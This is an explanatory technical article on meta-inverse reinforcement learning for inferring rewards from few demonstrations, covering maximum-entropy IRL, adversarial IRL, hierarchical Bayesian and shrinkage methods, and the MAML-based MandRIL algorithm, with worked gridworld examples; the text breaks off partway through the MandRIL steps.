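# Meta-inverse reinforcement learning for few-shot reward inference

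## Why a few demonstrations do not settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a demonstrator wants from a record of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores each state or state-action pair, and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. Writing the reward function can be harder than doing the task. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples of tasks that people do easily but would struggle to specify as a reward. With IRL, people only have to perform the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that accounts for what they did.

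A single demonstration is compatible with many reward functions. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning (meta-IRL) methods address this problem when demonstrations are scarce. The algorithm first uses demonstrations of many related tasks to summarize what rewards for such tasks tend to look like. It then combines this summary with one or a few demonstrations of a new task to infer that task's reward. The summary has to supply the information about the reward that the new demonstrations leave out.

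### A robot in a house

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) motivates the problem with a robot that moves through a home. In a toy version of that example, the floor plan is a grid of 100 cells, and at each step the robot moves one cell north, south, east or west, or stays where it is. The kitchen is 12 steps from the hall, but a person steers the robot between them in 14 steps because the path bends round a rug.

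The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (the four moves and staying put), a transition distribution P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), whose return is the discounted total R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). An optimal policy maximizes expected return. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by a person or a trained policy performing the task. In IRL, the observer has the demonstrations and every part of the MDP except r,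 though a simulator may take the place of the transition probabilities.

A few demonstrations can fit several different rewards. Suppose a person guides a robot to the kitchen along a path that goes around a rug. The person may want the robot to reach the kitchen and stay off the rug. Or the rug may be irrelevant, and the person was avoiding a child playing on it. Or the kitchen may matter only because the charger is there, in which case the person would send the robot somewhere else if the charger moved.

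### Many rewards, one behaviour

If the reward is zero in every state, all policies earn the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. The same is true of any other constant reward. Gleave and Habryka (2018) use the zero reward in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show that IRL is ill-posed. This problem has been known since the field began. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell started *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

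A subtler ambiguity survives after one has thrown out the constant rewards. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and replace the reward by

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change, potential-based shaping, preserves optimal policies. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, so with γ below 1 and an episode that never ends, their discounted sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. In the house, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the kitchen, and ignore discounting. The robot then gains one point for each step towards the kitchen and loses one for each step away. It gains exactly 12 points from shaping on every route from the hall to the kitchen, including detours, so the ranking of routes does not change. But someone reading the shaped reward would conclude that the owner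 values walking towards the kitchen for its own sake.

Shaping a reward leaves the best plan unchanged as long as the environment's dynamics stay the same, but it can lead to a bad plan when they change. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example with three states. An agent in state S can take action a to reach A or action b to reach B, and from either it returns to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A shaped version gives the same rewards one step earlier, for choosing a or b. Under both rewards, the best plan is to move back and forth between S and A. If the actions' effects are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the true reward favours b but the shaped reward still favours a. An agent that follows the shaped reward therefore receives a true reward of −1 on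 every round trip.

Demonstrations also leave the reward uncertain in places the demonstrator never visited. A path of 14 steps touches at most 15 of the 100 cells, and the observer can assign quite different rewards to the other 85 without contradicting the record. Gleave and Toyer point out that these differences, unlike shaping, can change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed starting distribution, the reward changes that preserve the optimal behaviour are shaping terms, changes at state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero, and sums of the two. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the expert's behaviour completely, whereas a single demonstration leaves most of the house unseen.

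### The maximum-entropy model

To choose among rewards, one needs a model of how behaviour depends on them. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the most widely used one in 2008. In maximum-entropy IRL, trajectories become exponentially more likely as their return rises. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the probability of a feasible trajectory is

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

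where Z, the normalising constant or partition function, is the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over all feasible trajectories τ′. If one route to the kitchen has a return one point higher than another, the demonstrator is about 2.7 times as likely to take it. Every feasible route keeps some probability, so the model can treat a clumsy demonstration as a random slip. The name comes from the principle behind it: among all the distributions that agree with the data, choose the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most spread out.

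The zero reward now explains the demonstration poorly. It makes all action sequences equally likely, so it gives the demonstrated 14-step path a probability of one in 5¹⁴, or about one in six billion. A reward that favours the kitchen gives that path a much higher probability. The scale of the reward now matters too, since doubling all rewards makes the predicted demonstrator less random.

The formula goes wrong when actions have random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a choice between a safe path that always reaches the goal in two steps and a shortcut that reaches it in one step half of the time and otherwise ends in a state with reward −100. If one simply multiplies the transition probabilities into the formula, a lucky outcome looks like something the agent can buy for a fee of log 2, roughly 0.7 points. With a small enough discount factor, the model then predicts that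 the agent prefers the shortcut, even though the safe path always has the higher expected return. The repair is to count only the randomness in the agent's own choices, each conditional on what the agent knows at the time. This quantity is the causal entropy, and it leads to a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in s. The recursion is ordinary dynamic programming with the maximum replaced by a soft maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The resulting policy maximises expected return plus an entropy bonus. In a deterministic world it reproduces the simpler formula, with Z = exp V(s₀). Several meta-IRL papers, including the one by Xu and colleagues, start from the simpler formula, which is exact only in the deterministic case.

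Fitting the reward is then a matter of maximum likelihood. Let the reward depend on parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network. In the deterministic case the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is the average of R(τ) − log Z, and the loss is its negative. The gradient of the loss is

∇L(θ) = E_policy[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_demos[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)],

the first average running over trajectories of the policy that is optimal, in the soft sense above, for the current reward, and the second over the demonstrations. If θ is just a table with one number per cell, this reduces to expected visits minus demonstrated visits. Suppose the demonstration passes through the kitchen doorway once, and the current policy passes through it in 30% of its runs. Ignoring discounting, the gradient for that cell is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and a step of gradient descent raises its reward. A cell on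 the far side of the rug, where the policy makes 0.4 visits on average and the demonstration none, has a gradient of +0.4, and its reward falls.

With one demonstration, the same thing happens to every cell the person did not cross, whether they were avoiding it or had no reason to go there. Xu and colleagues compare this to fitting a probability density to a handful of points. Random dynamics add another difficulty. Gleave and Toyer's derivation of this gradient replaces the next states observed in the data with their true probabilities. They call this reasonable when the set of demonstrations is large enough, which it is not in a few-shot problem.

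More data would cure the overfitting, but not the shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suppose that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly, and show that for any function v of the state whatsoever the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces exactly that policy (with the entropy bonus at unit weight). A count of unknowns makes this plausible. With 100 cells and five actions the reward has 500 entries. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each cell must sum to one, and one free number per cell remains. The optimal policy for a given reward is unique under the entropy bonus, but *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has to adopt a convention, a least-squares criterion, to pick one representative from the rewards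 that fit a given policy.

Removing the free numbers requires a different kind of information. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine that reward up to a constant. Economists, who call the same model dynamic discrete choice, usually fix the reward of one action in every state by assumption. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the classic application to replacing bus engines, where that action is "replace the engine" and its cost is part of the model's specification. For the household robot, somebody would have to know in advance the reward for staying put in each cell.

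### Why the normalising constant is expensive

Computing Z by listing all 14-step action sequences in the toy house would mean adding up about six billion terms. Dynamic programming instead computes Z through the recursion for V, with repeated sweeps over 100 cells and five actions. But Z depends on the reward, so every gradient step on θ requires solving the planning problem again. This is easy with 100 cells, but a robot arm whose state consists of seven joint angles and seven velocities would have 10¹⁴ states on a grid with ten values for each. The recursion also requires the transition probabilities, which nobody knows exactly for a real arm. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls Z intractable when the state and action spaces are large or continuous, or the dynamics are unknown.

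Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2016, addresses this problem by sampling. A policy generates trajectories, and the algorithm reweights them to approximate those the model would produce. After each change of reward, a little reinforcement learning keeps the policy close to where the samples are needed. Adversarial IRL grew out of this idea.

### Adversarial IRL

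Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, pits a classifier against a policy. The classifier, or discriminator, receives a state-action pair and estimates the probability that it came from the expert and not from the learner's policy π. Its form is fixed:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

In D, only the learned score f has adjustable parameters, and the policy's probability π(a | s) is a known number. Training repeats three steps. First, the current policy runs in the environment to produce trajectories. Next, logistic regression adjusts f so that D is high on expert data and low on the policy's data. Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D).

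That choice of reward ties the procedure to the maximum-entropy model. Since 1 − D = π / (exp f + π), the ratio D / (1 − D) equals exp f / π, and its logarithm is f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Summed over a trajectory, this is the return under f plus an entropy bonus, so training moves the policy towards the maximum-entropy policy for f without computing Z. For example, if exp f = 0.5 for an action that the policy takes with probability 0.25, then D = 2/3 and the reward is log 2, about 0.69, which encourages the action. Once the policy takes it half of the time, D is 1/2 and the reward is zero.

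If training reaches its ideal end point, the policy is indistinguishable from the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, and f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), where π_E is the expert's policy. By the recursion above, this equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of action a over the state's overall value. It is a good score for imitating the expert in the same environment, but as a reward it is heavily shaped, and Kang observes that it contains no information beyond the expert's choice probabilities.

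Fu and colleagues therefore build shaping into the score and hope to strip it off afterwards:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term g is meant to represent the reward and h the shaping potential. If the true reward depends only on the state and the world is deterministic, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to the expression in g and h and rearranging gives a function of s alone on one side and a function of s′ alone on the other. All states reachable in one step from the same s must therefore have the same value of h − V. If chains of these shared predecessors connect the whole state space, h − V is a constant c everywhere, and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c. This is the true reward plus a constant, which does not affect any decision.

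Kang shows what fails without each condition. When the reward depends on actions, every shaped version fits again. Under random dynamics, h(s′) varies with the outcome while the advantage does not, and the ambiguity can persist even after averaging over outcomes. If the chains of shared origins fall into separate groups, each group can have its own constant. If training stops short of the ideal end point, f need not be the expert's advantage. Gleave and Toyer add that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching that point.

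The requirement about chains, which Fu and colleagues named decomposability, is easy to violate by accident. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid where the robot has to move at every step. As on a checkerboard, white squares have only black neighbours and black squares only white ones, so no chain connects the two colours. Adding a "stay" action, as in the house above, fixes this. It is unclear whether the usual benchmarks meet the requirement. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments do, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the field's standard simulated-robot tasks do. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that some environments satisfy decomposability and still do not allow the reward to be recovered. It instead proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix, which in effect requires that only constant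 functions are unchanged by averaging over next states. A companion analysis, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), attributes much of the practical trouble to the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithms inside AIRL.

Experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest that the decomposition is useful even where nobody can verify the theory. They inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. With a state-only g, the reward carried over to the altered ant, which scored 130.3 on average over five runs, less than half the 315.5 from training on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8. When the body stayed the same, the state-only restriction lowered the score. On a simulated running "cheetah", AIRL scored 1,839.8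 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. Each algorithm in the cheetah comparison had 50 demonstrations of a single task.

### Learning from other tasks

A household won't put up with giving fifty demonstrations of each errand, but it may have recordings of other errands, such as trips to the charger, the bedroom or the front door. Meta-learning treats these errands as tasks drawn from a distribution p(𝒯). In meta-training, an algorithm learns from a set of tasks drawn from p(𝒯), called the meta-training set. In meta-testing, it receives a few demonstrations of a task outside that set and has to infer the reward. The standard assumption is that the new task comes from the same distribution. Xu and colleagues make meta-training resemble meta-testing by splitting each training task's demonstrations into two disjoint parts. The algorithm infers a reward from the first part,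 and the likelihood of the second part under that reward measures how good the inference was.

Methods differ in what they transfer from the old tasks to the new one. They can transfer starting parameters for the reward network, as in model-agnostic meta-learning, or a way of inferring a context variable, which is a hidden code for the task. In the house example, the transferred knowledge would be that errands end at a handful of landmarks and that rugs and children are always to be avoided, so much less would have to be inferred from a single path.

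This knowledge helps with some of the gaps described above more than others. It can fill in rewards for the 85 unseen cells, because other errands will have crossed many of them. It does not by itself remove the ambiguity from shaping. The theorem of Cao and colleagues requires the same reward in different environments, whereas meta-IRL usually has different rewards in one environment, so each task adds its own set of free numbers. Yu and colleagues accordingly count an inferred reward as successful if it induces the same optimal policies as the true reward, even if the two are not equal.

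Meta-IRL differs from both multi-task IRL and one-shot imitation. In multi-task IRL, the goal is a good reward for each task in the data, and pooling helps because related tasks have similar rewards. Xu and colleagues explicitly reject this objective and accept rewards that explain the training tasks less well if the result adapts faster to a new task. One-shot imitation uses no reward; a policy takes a demonstration as an extra input and copies the behaviour. This is simpler and often works well, but Yu and colleagues stress that a copied policy does not transfer when the task stays the same and the dynamics change, as with the ant with two disabled legs. An experiment that scores behaviour only in an unchanged environment therefore cannot distinguish reward inference from imitation.

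"Few-shot" refers only to the number of demonstrations of the new task. In Gleave and Habryka's grid experiment, that number ranges from 1 to 100, but each of the two other tasks comes with 1,000 demonstrations, so a one-shot run uses 2,001 trajectories in all. The term also doesn't cover computation or simulator time. Fu and colleagues used 10,000 simulated steps for each update of the ant's policy, and turning an inferred reward into behaviour on a new task requires training another policy. Their demonstrations came from policies they had trained on the true reward, so a researcher can easily generate more, whereas Gleave and Habryka note that demonstrations from people are costly.

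## Pulling each task's reward towards a shared average

A learner can use old tasks by assuming that the new task's reward resembles theirs. It averages the rewards of the tasks it knows and pulls its estimate for each task towards that average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it matters most for tasks with few demonstrations. The first IRL methods to do this used a Bayesian formulation, which is general but very hard to compute. Later methods added one term to the maximum-entropy objective.

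### A prior over priors

Bayesian IRL treats the unknown reward as a random quantity. It starts from a prior distribution p(r), the plausibility of each reward before anyone has demonstrated anything, and uses Bayes' theorem to obtain the posterior

p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) p(r),

where D is the set of demonstrations. The posterior can keep several explanations of the path round the rug, each with its own probability. But somebody has to choose the prior, and with a single demonstration that choice largely decides the answer.

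Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, learn the prior from the other tasks. In their model, every task's reward comes from the same distribution ψ. Nobody knows ψ, so they place a second distribution over it, the hyperprior. Given the reward rₘ of task m, the demonstrator chooses actions with probability

πₘ(a | s) ∝ exp(cₘ Q*ₘ(s, a)),

where Q*ₘ(s, a) is the best expected return available after taking action a in state s, and cₘ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At cₘ = 0 the choices are random, and as cₘ grows they approach the optimal policy.

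Under this model, a demonstration of one errand is evidence about the others. If the demonstrations of 19 errands all go round rugs, the posterior for ψ concentrates on distributions in which rugs have low reward. The robot can then expect rugs to have low reward in the 20th errand too, even if the only demonstration of that errand never came near one. Empirical Bayes, a variant that needs less computation, picks the single ψ that fits best and treats it as known. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf keep the whole distribution over ψ, which is safer when there are only a few tasks to learn it from.

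They tested the model on small problems. In one experiment, they generated random MDPs and gave the learner one 50-step demonstration of each task. A sampler for the hierarchical model found better policies than a "flat" sampler that assumed one reward for all the demonstrations. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical model's advantage increased and the flat model slowly got worse. The rewards came from a hierarchical distribution of the kind the model assumes, so the experiment shows what the method gains when its assumptions hold.

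### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

With 100 cells and 20 errands, the hierarchical posterior covers 2,000 reward values as well as ψ and the reliability numbers. The probability of a demonstration depends on the reward through Q*, and computing Q* requires solving a planning problem. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even for one task, the posterior has an analytic form only in a few special cases.

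The usual substitute is sampling. The simplest algorithm that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf propose draws a ψ, then a reward and a reliability for every task. It solves every task's planning problem and weights the whole draw by the probability it gives to all the demonstrations together. That weight is a product over tasks, so if there are 20 tasks and one draw in ten fits any given task well, only one in 10²⁰ fits them all, and almost all the planning is wasted. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler can stay near good guesses because it moves in steps from one guess to another, but it still has to plan for each new reward. On a chain of five states, it did only slightly better than plain sampling.

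Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also worked in the other direction, sampling policies that fit the demonstrations and then working out which rewards would make those policies nearly optimal. They prove a bound on this method's expected error in the estimated values. With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the bound is about 0.7 for values that can reach 20. However, the theorem covers only a finite list of candidate rewards, and that list would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries even if each of the 100 cells could only be "good" or "bad".

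Gleave and Habryka judged inference in the hierarchical model intractable even for moderately sized MDPs with finitely many states. Single-task Bayesian IRL has since become much more scalable. Bajgar and colleagues approximate the posterior over Q* with a Gaussian distribution whose parameters a neural network learns. A reward then follows from Q* in one step,

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)],

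so the algorithm never has to plan from a guessed reward. It learned two Atari games from raw pixels. But its prior is fixed in advance, and learning that prior from related tasks would be a further step.

### From a distribution to a penalty

It takes less computation to look for one good reward per task than to infer a posterior. *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) assumes that a demonstrator has a baseline reward for every state and changes it as little as possible for each task. For example, a person crossing rough ground dislikes steep slopes equally wherever they are going, and only the goal changes. The algorithm fits the baseline and all the task rewards together, minimising the IRL loss of each task plus a penalty on the difference between its reward and the baseline.

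Li and Burdick compared four penalties on simulated hilly terrain, measuring the correlation between learned and true rewards. Sharing a baseline improved accuracy considerably. The best penalty on average was the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. This makes sense if tasks differ greatly in a few states, such as the goal. Where a task's reward is 10 above the baseline, a penalty of half the squared difference is 50, while the Huber loss is only 9.5. A penalty based on entropy did very badly.

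Pulling tasks towards their mean was not new. *Clustered Multi-Task Learning* (2008) already describes such a penalty for ordinary prediction problems, where the unknowns are weight vectors. Gleave and Habryka brought it into maximum-causal-entropy IRL, because a separate fit for every task needs a full set of costly demonstrations each time. Let θᵢ be the reward parameters of task i, θ̄ the mean of these parameters over all tasks, and ℓᵢ(θᵢ) the average log-likelihood of task i's demonstrations. The algorithm maximises

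Jᵢ(θᵢ) = ℓᵢ(θᵢ) − (λ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the pull. Since nobody knows the right average in advance, the algorithm recomputes θ̄ from the current estimates as training goes on.

With one number per cell, the gradient of ℓᵢ is again demonstrated visits minus expected visits. If F stands for these visit counts, the penalty changes the gradient to

∇Jᵢ = F(demonstrations) − F(policy) − λ(θᵢ − θ̄).

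This treats θ̄ as a constant, although it moves with θᵢ. That causes no error if the objectives of all the tasks are summed, because deviations from a mean sum to zero and the extra terms cancel. Gleave and Habryka's printed loss has a plus sign before the penalty. Maximising it would push the tasks' parameters apart, and minimising it would make the demonstrations improbable. Their printed gradient has the minus sign needed to pull each θᵢ towards θ̄.

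In the house, the demonstration never enters the cell on the far side of the rug. Without a penalty, that cell's reward keeps falling as long as the policy makes any visits there. With λ = 0.1, the reward stops falling at one point below the shared average if the policy by then makes 0.1 visits, because 0 − 0.1 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0. In a cell that neither the demonstration nor the policy reaches, only the penalty changes the reward, which settles at the average.

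The shaping ambiguity remains, because adding the same shaping term to every task's reward leaves the differences θᵢ − θ̄ unchanged, provided the parameters can express such a term.

### How far the data move the estimate

The penalty can be read as a Gaussian prior on θᵢ with mean θ̄ and variance τ² in every direction. The logarithm of the prior density is −‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²/(2τ²) plus a constant. Adding this to the total log-likelihood of the demonstrations gives the log-posterior, up to a constant, and maximizing it gives the most probable reward. With a single demonstration, the total and average log-likelihoods are the same, so this is the objective above with λ = 1/τ². A large λ therefore corresponds to assuming that tasks differ little.

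A case with one weight w shows the effect. Suppose that the prior for w has mean 0 and variance 1, and that each observation equals w plus Gaussian noise of variance 4. After n observations with average x̄, the log-posterior is, up to a constant,

−n(x̄ − w)²/8 − w²/2.

Setting its derivative to zero gives w = n x̄ / (n + 4). If the observations average 3, the estimate is 0.6 after one observation and 2.5 after 20. The single observation has a weight of only one fifth because it is much noisier than the prior.

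Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives the general formula. The estimate is ω times the task's own estimate plus (1 − ω) times the shared mean, with

ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where V is the sampling variance of the task's own estimate, here 4/n. When the prior is right, shrinkage cuts the expected squared error from 4 to 0.8 after one observation, but only from 0.2 to about 0.17 after 20. Most of the benefit therefore comes in the few-shot range.

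Raj applied the formula to 1,394 people who had scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100, each using the scale differently. The task was to convert a reward model's output into each person's scores. The typical error was 25.52 points with a single conversion for everybody, 23.73 with a separate conversion for each person, and 23.33 when the separate conversions were shrunk towards the shared average. Most of the improvement came from giving each person a separate conversion. These people rated the replies directly, whereas IRL has to infer a reward from demonstrations, which also depend on how the demonstrator plans, so the Gaussian formula is at best an approximation there.

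Gleave and Habryka's printed loss sums the log-likelihood over trajectories, but their gradient averages the visit counts over trajectories. Summing lets the data eventually outweigh the prior, as in the example, while averaging keeps the penalty's pull equally strong as demonstrations are added. Averaging is therefore equivalent to using a prior variance of 1/(Nλ) for N trajectories. At λ = 0.1, that variance is 10 for one trajectory and 0.01 for 1,000. In the one-weight example with λ = 1, averaging would keep the estimate at 0.6 regardless of the number of demonstrations.

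### Gold and silver on a small grid

Gleave and Habryka tested the method on a 9×9 grid of walls, dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. They defined three reward functions that assign the same values to dirt, grass and lava. Under reward A, silver is favourable and gold is neutral; the reverse holds under B, and both are favourable under A+B. The algorithm was given the transition probabilities but not the type of each cell, so it had to learn a separate reward for each one.

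The researchers used each of the three rewards in turn as the target, with 1 to 100 trajectories for the target and 1,000 for each of the others. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They then computed the best policy for the inferred reward and scored that policy with the true reward.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Shrinkage towards the mean | Near-optimal in all five runs after two trajectories, and in the best run after one |
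| Single-task IRL | Needed 50 or more trajectories even in the best run; several runs still had negative total reward after 100 |
| Joint training on all the demonstrations as if they were one task | Good on A+B; never a positive total reward on A or B |

Joint training fails on A and B because the target's demonstrations are such a small share of the data. A single target trajectory is 1 part in 2,001, and even 100 make up less than 5%. It succeeds on A+B only because good behaviour under A or B is also nearly optimal when both metals are valuable.

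With no target demonstrations, every method failed on A and B because the average of the other tasks' rewards favours the wrong metal. If a liking scores 1 and neutrality scores 0, the other two rewards average 1 for gold and 0.5 for silver when A is the target, although A prefers silver. A learner that mixes this average with A's true values will rank silver above gold only if the target's own data have a weight of more than one third. The one or two demonstrations must therefore have supplied real information about the target, as Gleave and Habryka also conclude.

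The evidence is still narrow. The experiment has one map and three rewards, two of which overlap with the third by design. The demonstrations were generated from the same maximum-causal-entropy model that the algorithm fits, so the algorithm was not tested on people who plan badly or change their minds. The main comparison plots only the best of five seeds for each method, but Gleave and Habryka report that shrinkage succeeded in all five runs, which makes its two-trajectory result more convincing than the plot alone would.

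### Choosing the strength of the pull

Gleave and Habryka tried λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, this time plotting the mean over seeds with 95% confidence intervals. With few trajectories, results at 0.01 varied a lot between seeds, as expected when the learner relies mostly on one or two paths. Results at 1 also varied a lot, and they conjecture that such a strong prior makes the answer very sensitive to the particular trajectories in the other two tasks. Another possible reason, based on the gold and silver arithmetic, is that when the pull leaves the two metals nearly tied, a small difference between seeds can reverse the plan.

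The middle value, which the main comparison uses, had the highest mean and the lowest variance. By 20 trajectories all three values gave near-optimal policies, so the choice matters mainly when demonstrations are scarcest. But the sweep scored policies with the true reward, which a household with two demonstrations would not have. Raj instead estimates τ² from the data, by subtracting the variance due to sampling noise from the variance of the separate estimates across people. This works with more than a thousand raters but would be very unreliable with three tasks.

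### When one average is too crude

A single mean is a poor summary if tasks fall into distinct groups. Errands to the kitchen and errands to the front door may each be consistent, but their average describes neither. Some Bayesian methods therefore sort demonstrations into clusters. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how these *clustered* priors lead to an algorithm that updates the rewards and the assignment of trajectories to rewards until both stop changing. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) used clustering to recover two groups of demonstrators perfectly on a 10×10 grid. However, Gleave and Habryka object that clustering turns the problem into several single-task ones and makes no use of similarities between the clusters' rewards.

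*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) allows tasks to differ along a few shared directions. In the gridworld, two numbers, one for the liking for gold and one for silver, would be enough to tell the three rewards apart. The method represents the logarithms of each task's action probabilities, measured relative to a reference action, as a weighted mixture of k shared functions. It then converts each function into a reward component and mixes the components with the same weights. The computationally demanding conversion happens k times, however many tasks there are, and a new task adds only k weights. To remove the shaping ambiguity, the method assumes that in each state, a weighted average of the actions' rewards, with known weights, has a known value.

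Tran and colleagues inferred rewards for 128 tasks, using 500 recorded decisions for each. They measured how well these rewards correlated with the true ones in states that a task's own demonstrations had missed but other tasks' demonstrations had visited. The correlations were 0.88 in a driving simulation, 0.53 in a four-room maze and 0.78 in a simulated recommender system. Fitting each task separately, with rewards computed the same way, gave 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18. Fitting a single reward to all the tasks did poorly, as it had for Gleave and Habryka on A and B. All three environments were synthetic, and 500 decisions per task is far more data than one short path through a house.

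Both the plain average and the penalty on θ are poorly suited to rewards represented by neural networks. Gleave and Habryka point out that a small change in some of a network's parameters can alter the reward greatly, while a large change in others has almost no effect. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged but can change its parameters a lot, and averaging the parameters from before and after the swap may produce a quite different reward. Li and Burdick's penalty avoids this by comparing the rewards themselves, on all states or on the visited ones, but for a robot with a continuous state, someone has to choose which states to use. For neural networks, Gleave and Habryka therefore replaced the penalty with a learned starting point for the parameters, from which a few training steps should reach the reward of a new task.

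## Learning a starting point for the reward network

Training a neural network usually starts from random parameters, which have little influence on the result if there is plenty of data and many gradient steps. When there is only one demonstration and a few steps, the parameters cannot move far, so the learned reward depends heavily on where they started. A good starting point can therefore carry over what earlier tasks have in common. It also avoids the problem of averaging networks whose hidden units are in different orders, because every task starts from the same network and stays near it.

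### Model-agnostic meta-learning

The standard way to find such a starting point is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. "Model-agnostic" means the method works with any model trained by gradient descent, whether it classifies images or controls a robot.

Let θ be the shared starting parameters. For task i, MAML takes a gradient step on a small amount of that task's data, called the inner step:

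φᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢᵗʳ(θ).

Here Lᵢᵗʳ is the loss on the data used for adapting, α is the inner step size, and φᵢ are the adapted parameters. MAML then measures the loss of the adapted model on other data from the same task, Lᵢᵗᵉˢᵗ(φᵢ), and changes θ to reduce the sum of these losses over tasks:

θ ← θ − β Σᵢ ∇θ Lᵢᵗᵉˢᵗ(φᵢ).

The objective does not include the loss at θ, so a starting point can be bad for every task as long as one gradient step from it produces good parameters for each task.

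Suppose a model has one parameter φ and there are two tasks, with losses ½φ² and 0.1(φ − 10)². The sum of the losses is smallest at φ = 1.67. An inner step of size 1 from there solves the first task exactly but only moves φ to 3.33 for the second, where the loss is still 4.4. Starting at φ = 10 is better. The first task's loss is 50 there, but its gradient is steep enough that one step brings φ to 0, and the second task is already solved. MAML finds the start at 10 because it accounts for how fast each task can be learned.

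To compute the outer gradient, one has to differentiate through the inner step. By the chain rule,

∇θ Lᵗᵉˢᵗ(φ) = (I − α ∇²Lᵗʳ(θ)) ∇Lᵗᵉˢᵗ(φ),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²Lᵗʳ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, but the formula only needs the product of the Hessian with one vector. Finn and colleagues point out that standard software computes such products with one extra backward pass through the network. They also describe a first-order variant that leaves out the Hessian and uses ∇Lᵗᵉˢᵗ(φ) directly. Reptile, a related method, does without second derivatives as well.

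### MandRIL step by step

Xu and colleagues applied MAML to maximum-entropy IRL in 2019 and called the result Meta Reward and Intention Learning (MandRIL). In MandRIL, the model is a reward network r_θ, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of demonstrations. Both gradients are harder to obtain than in image classification, because the likelihood depends on the policy that is optimal for the current reward.

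For a trajectory τ, let μ_τ be the list of its visits to each state-action pair. One round of meta-training then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training tasks. For each task, draw one set of demonstrations for adapting and a disjoint set for testing.
2. Compute the reward r_θ for every state-action pair and solve for the maximum-entropy policy by dynamic programming.
3. Follow that policy forward through the known dynamics to get its expected visits, E_θ[μ]. Subtract the average visits in the adapting demonstrations, μ_tr.
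4. Convert this difference into a gradient for the network's parameters and take the inner step from θ to φ.
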